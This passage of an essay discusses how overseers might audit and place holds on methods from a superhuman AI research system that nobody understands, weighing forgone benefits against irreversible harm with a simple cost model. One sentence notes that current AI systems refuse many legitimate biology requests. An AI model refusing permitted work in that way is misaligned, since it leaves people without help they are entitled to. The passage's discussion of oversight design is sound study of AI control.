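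Auditors should also know the subject as well as specialists do, but a field that a research system has just created may have no specialists. A failed audit would still be useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that being unable to understand an advanced AI system is itself useful to know. If nobody can explain why the mineral is safe, overseers at least know that their approval would rest on trust in the research system.

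### What excessive holding would cost

A superhuman research system is valuable largely because it can discover things that people can't. If overseers hold back every method they don't understand, they may lose most of that value, and people may die of diseases the system could have cured. Current systems already refuse many legitimate biology requests, so overcaution is a practical concern.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) answer this objection to their view that science should preserve human understanding. They argue that society can use a finding before anyone can explain it, as long as scientists label it as verified but not yet understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would prioritise explaining findings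 whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse. In exceptional emergencies, they would also let research proceed without understanding if a democratic process approved it.

They argue that using something nobody understands also has a downside, because people lose the ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. They concede that waiting still has a downside too, since money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent finding new ones.

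The example of anaesthesia supports using holds more narrowly. A clinical trial measures whether a drug helps a limited number of patients, and doctors can stop giving it if something goes wrong. Full understanding matters less when such a trial can reveal the important dangers. Nobody could test the mineral's release this way, because the test itself could cause the irreversible spread that overseers fear.

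Suppose overseers can't understand 1,000 methods, and 2% of them, or 20, are forbidden. Holding them all forgoes benefits worth 980*B*, while permitting them all causes harm worth 20*H*. If *B* and *H* are the same for every method, holding them all is worthwhile only when *H* exceeds 49*B*. But if only 50 of the methods could spread or cause other irreversible harm, and overseers can identify those 50, they could hold them and permit the other 950. They would then lose at most 50*B* in benefits, although any forbidden methods among the 950 would still cause smaller harm. Identifying the 50 is the difficult part, because a research system that overlooked the effect of water would leave the mineral off the list.

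The harm from a hold also depends on how long it lasts. If the mineral needs a year of strength tests before anyone can sell it, a month-long test in a box of damp rock can run at the same time and add almost no delay. If the hold waits for a new branch of physics, we could lose the entire benefit. Overseers should name the person responsible for each hold, the evidence that would lift it and a date for review. Otherwise, a hold on a method that nobody asked for could last indefinitely, which would have the same effect as wrongly banning it.
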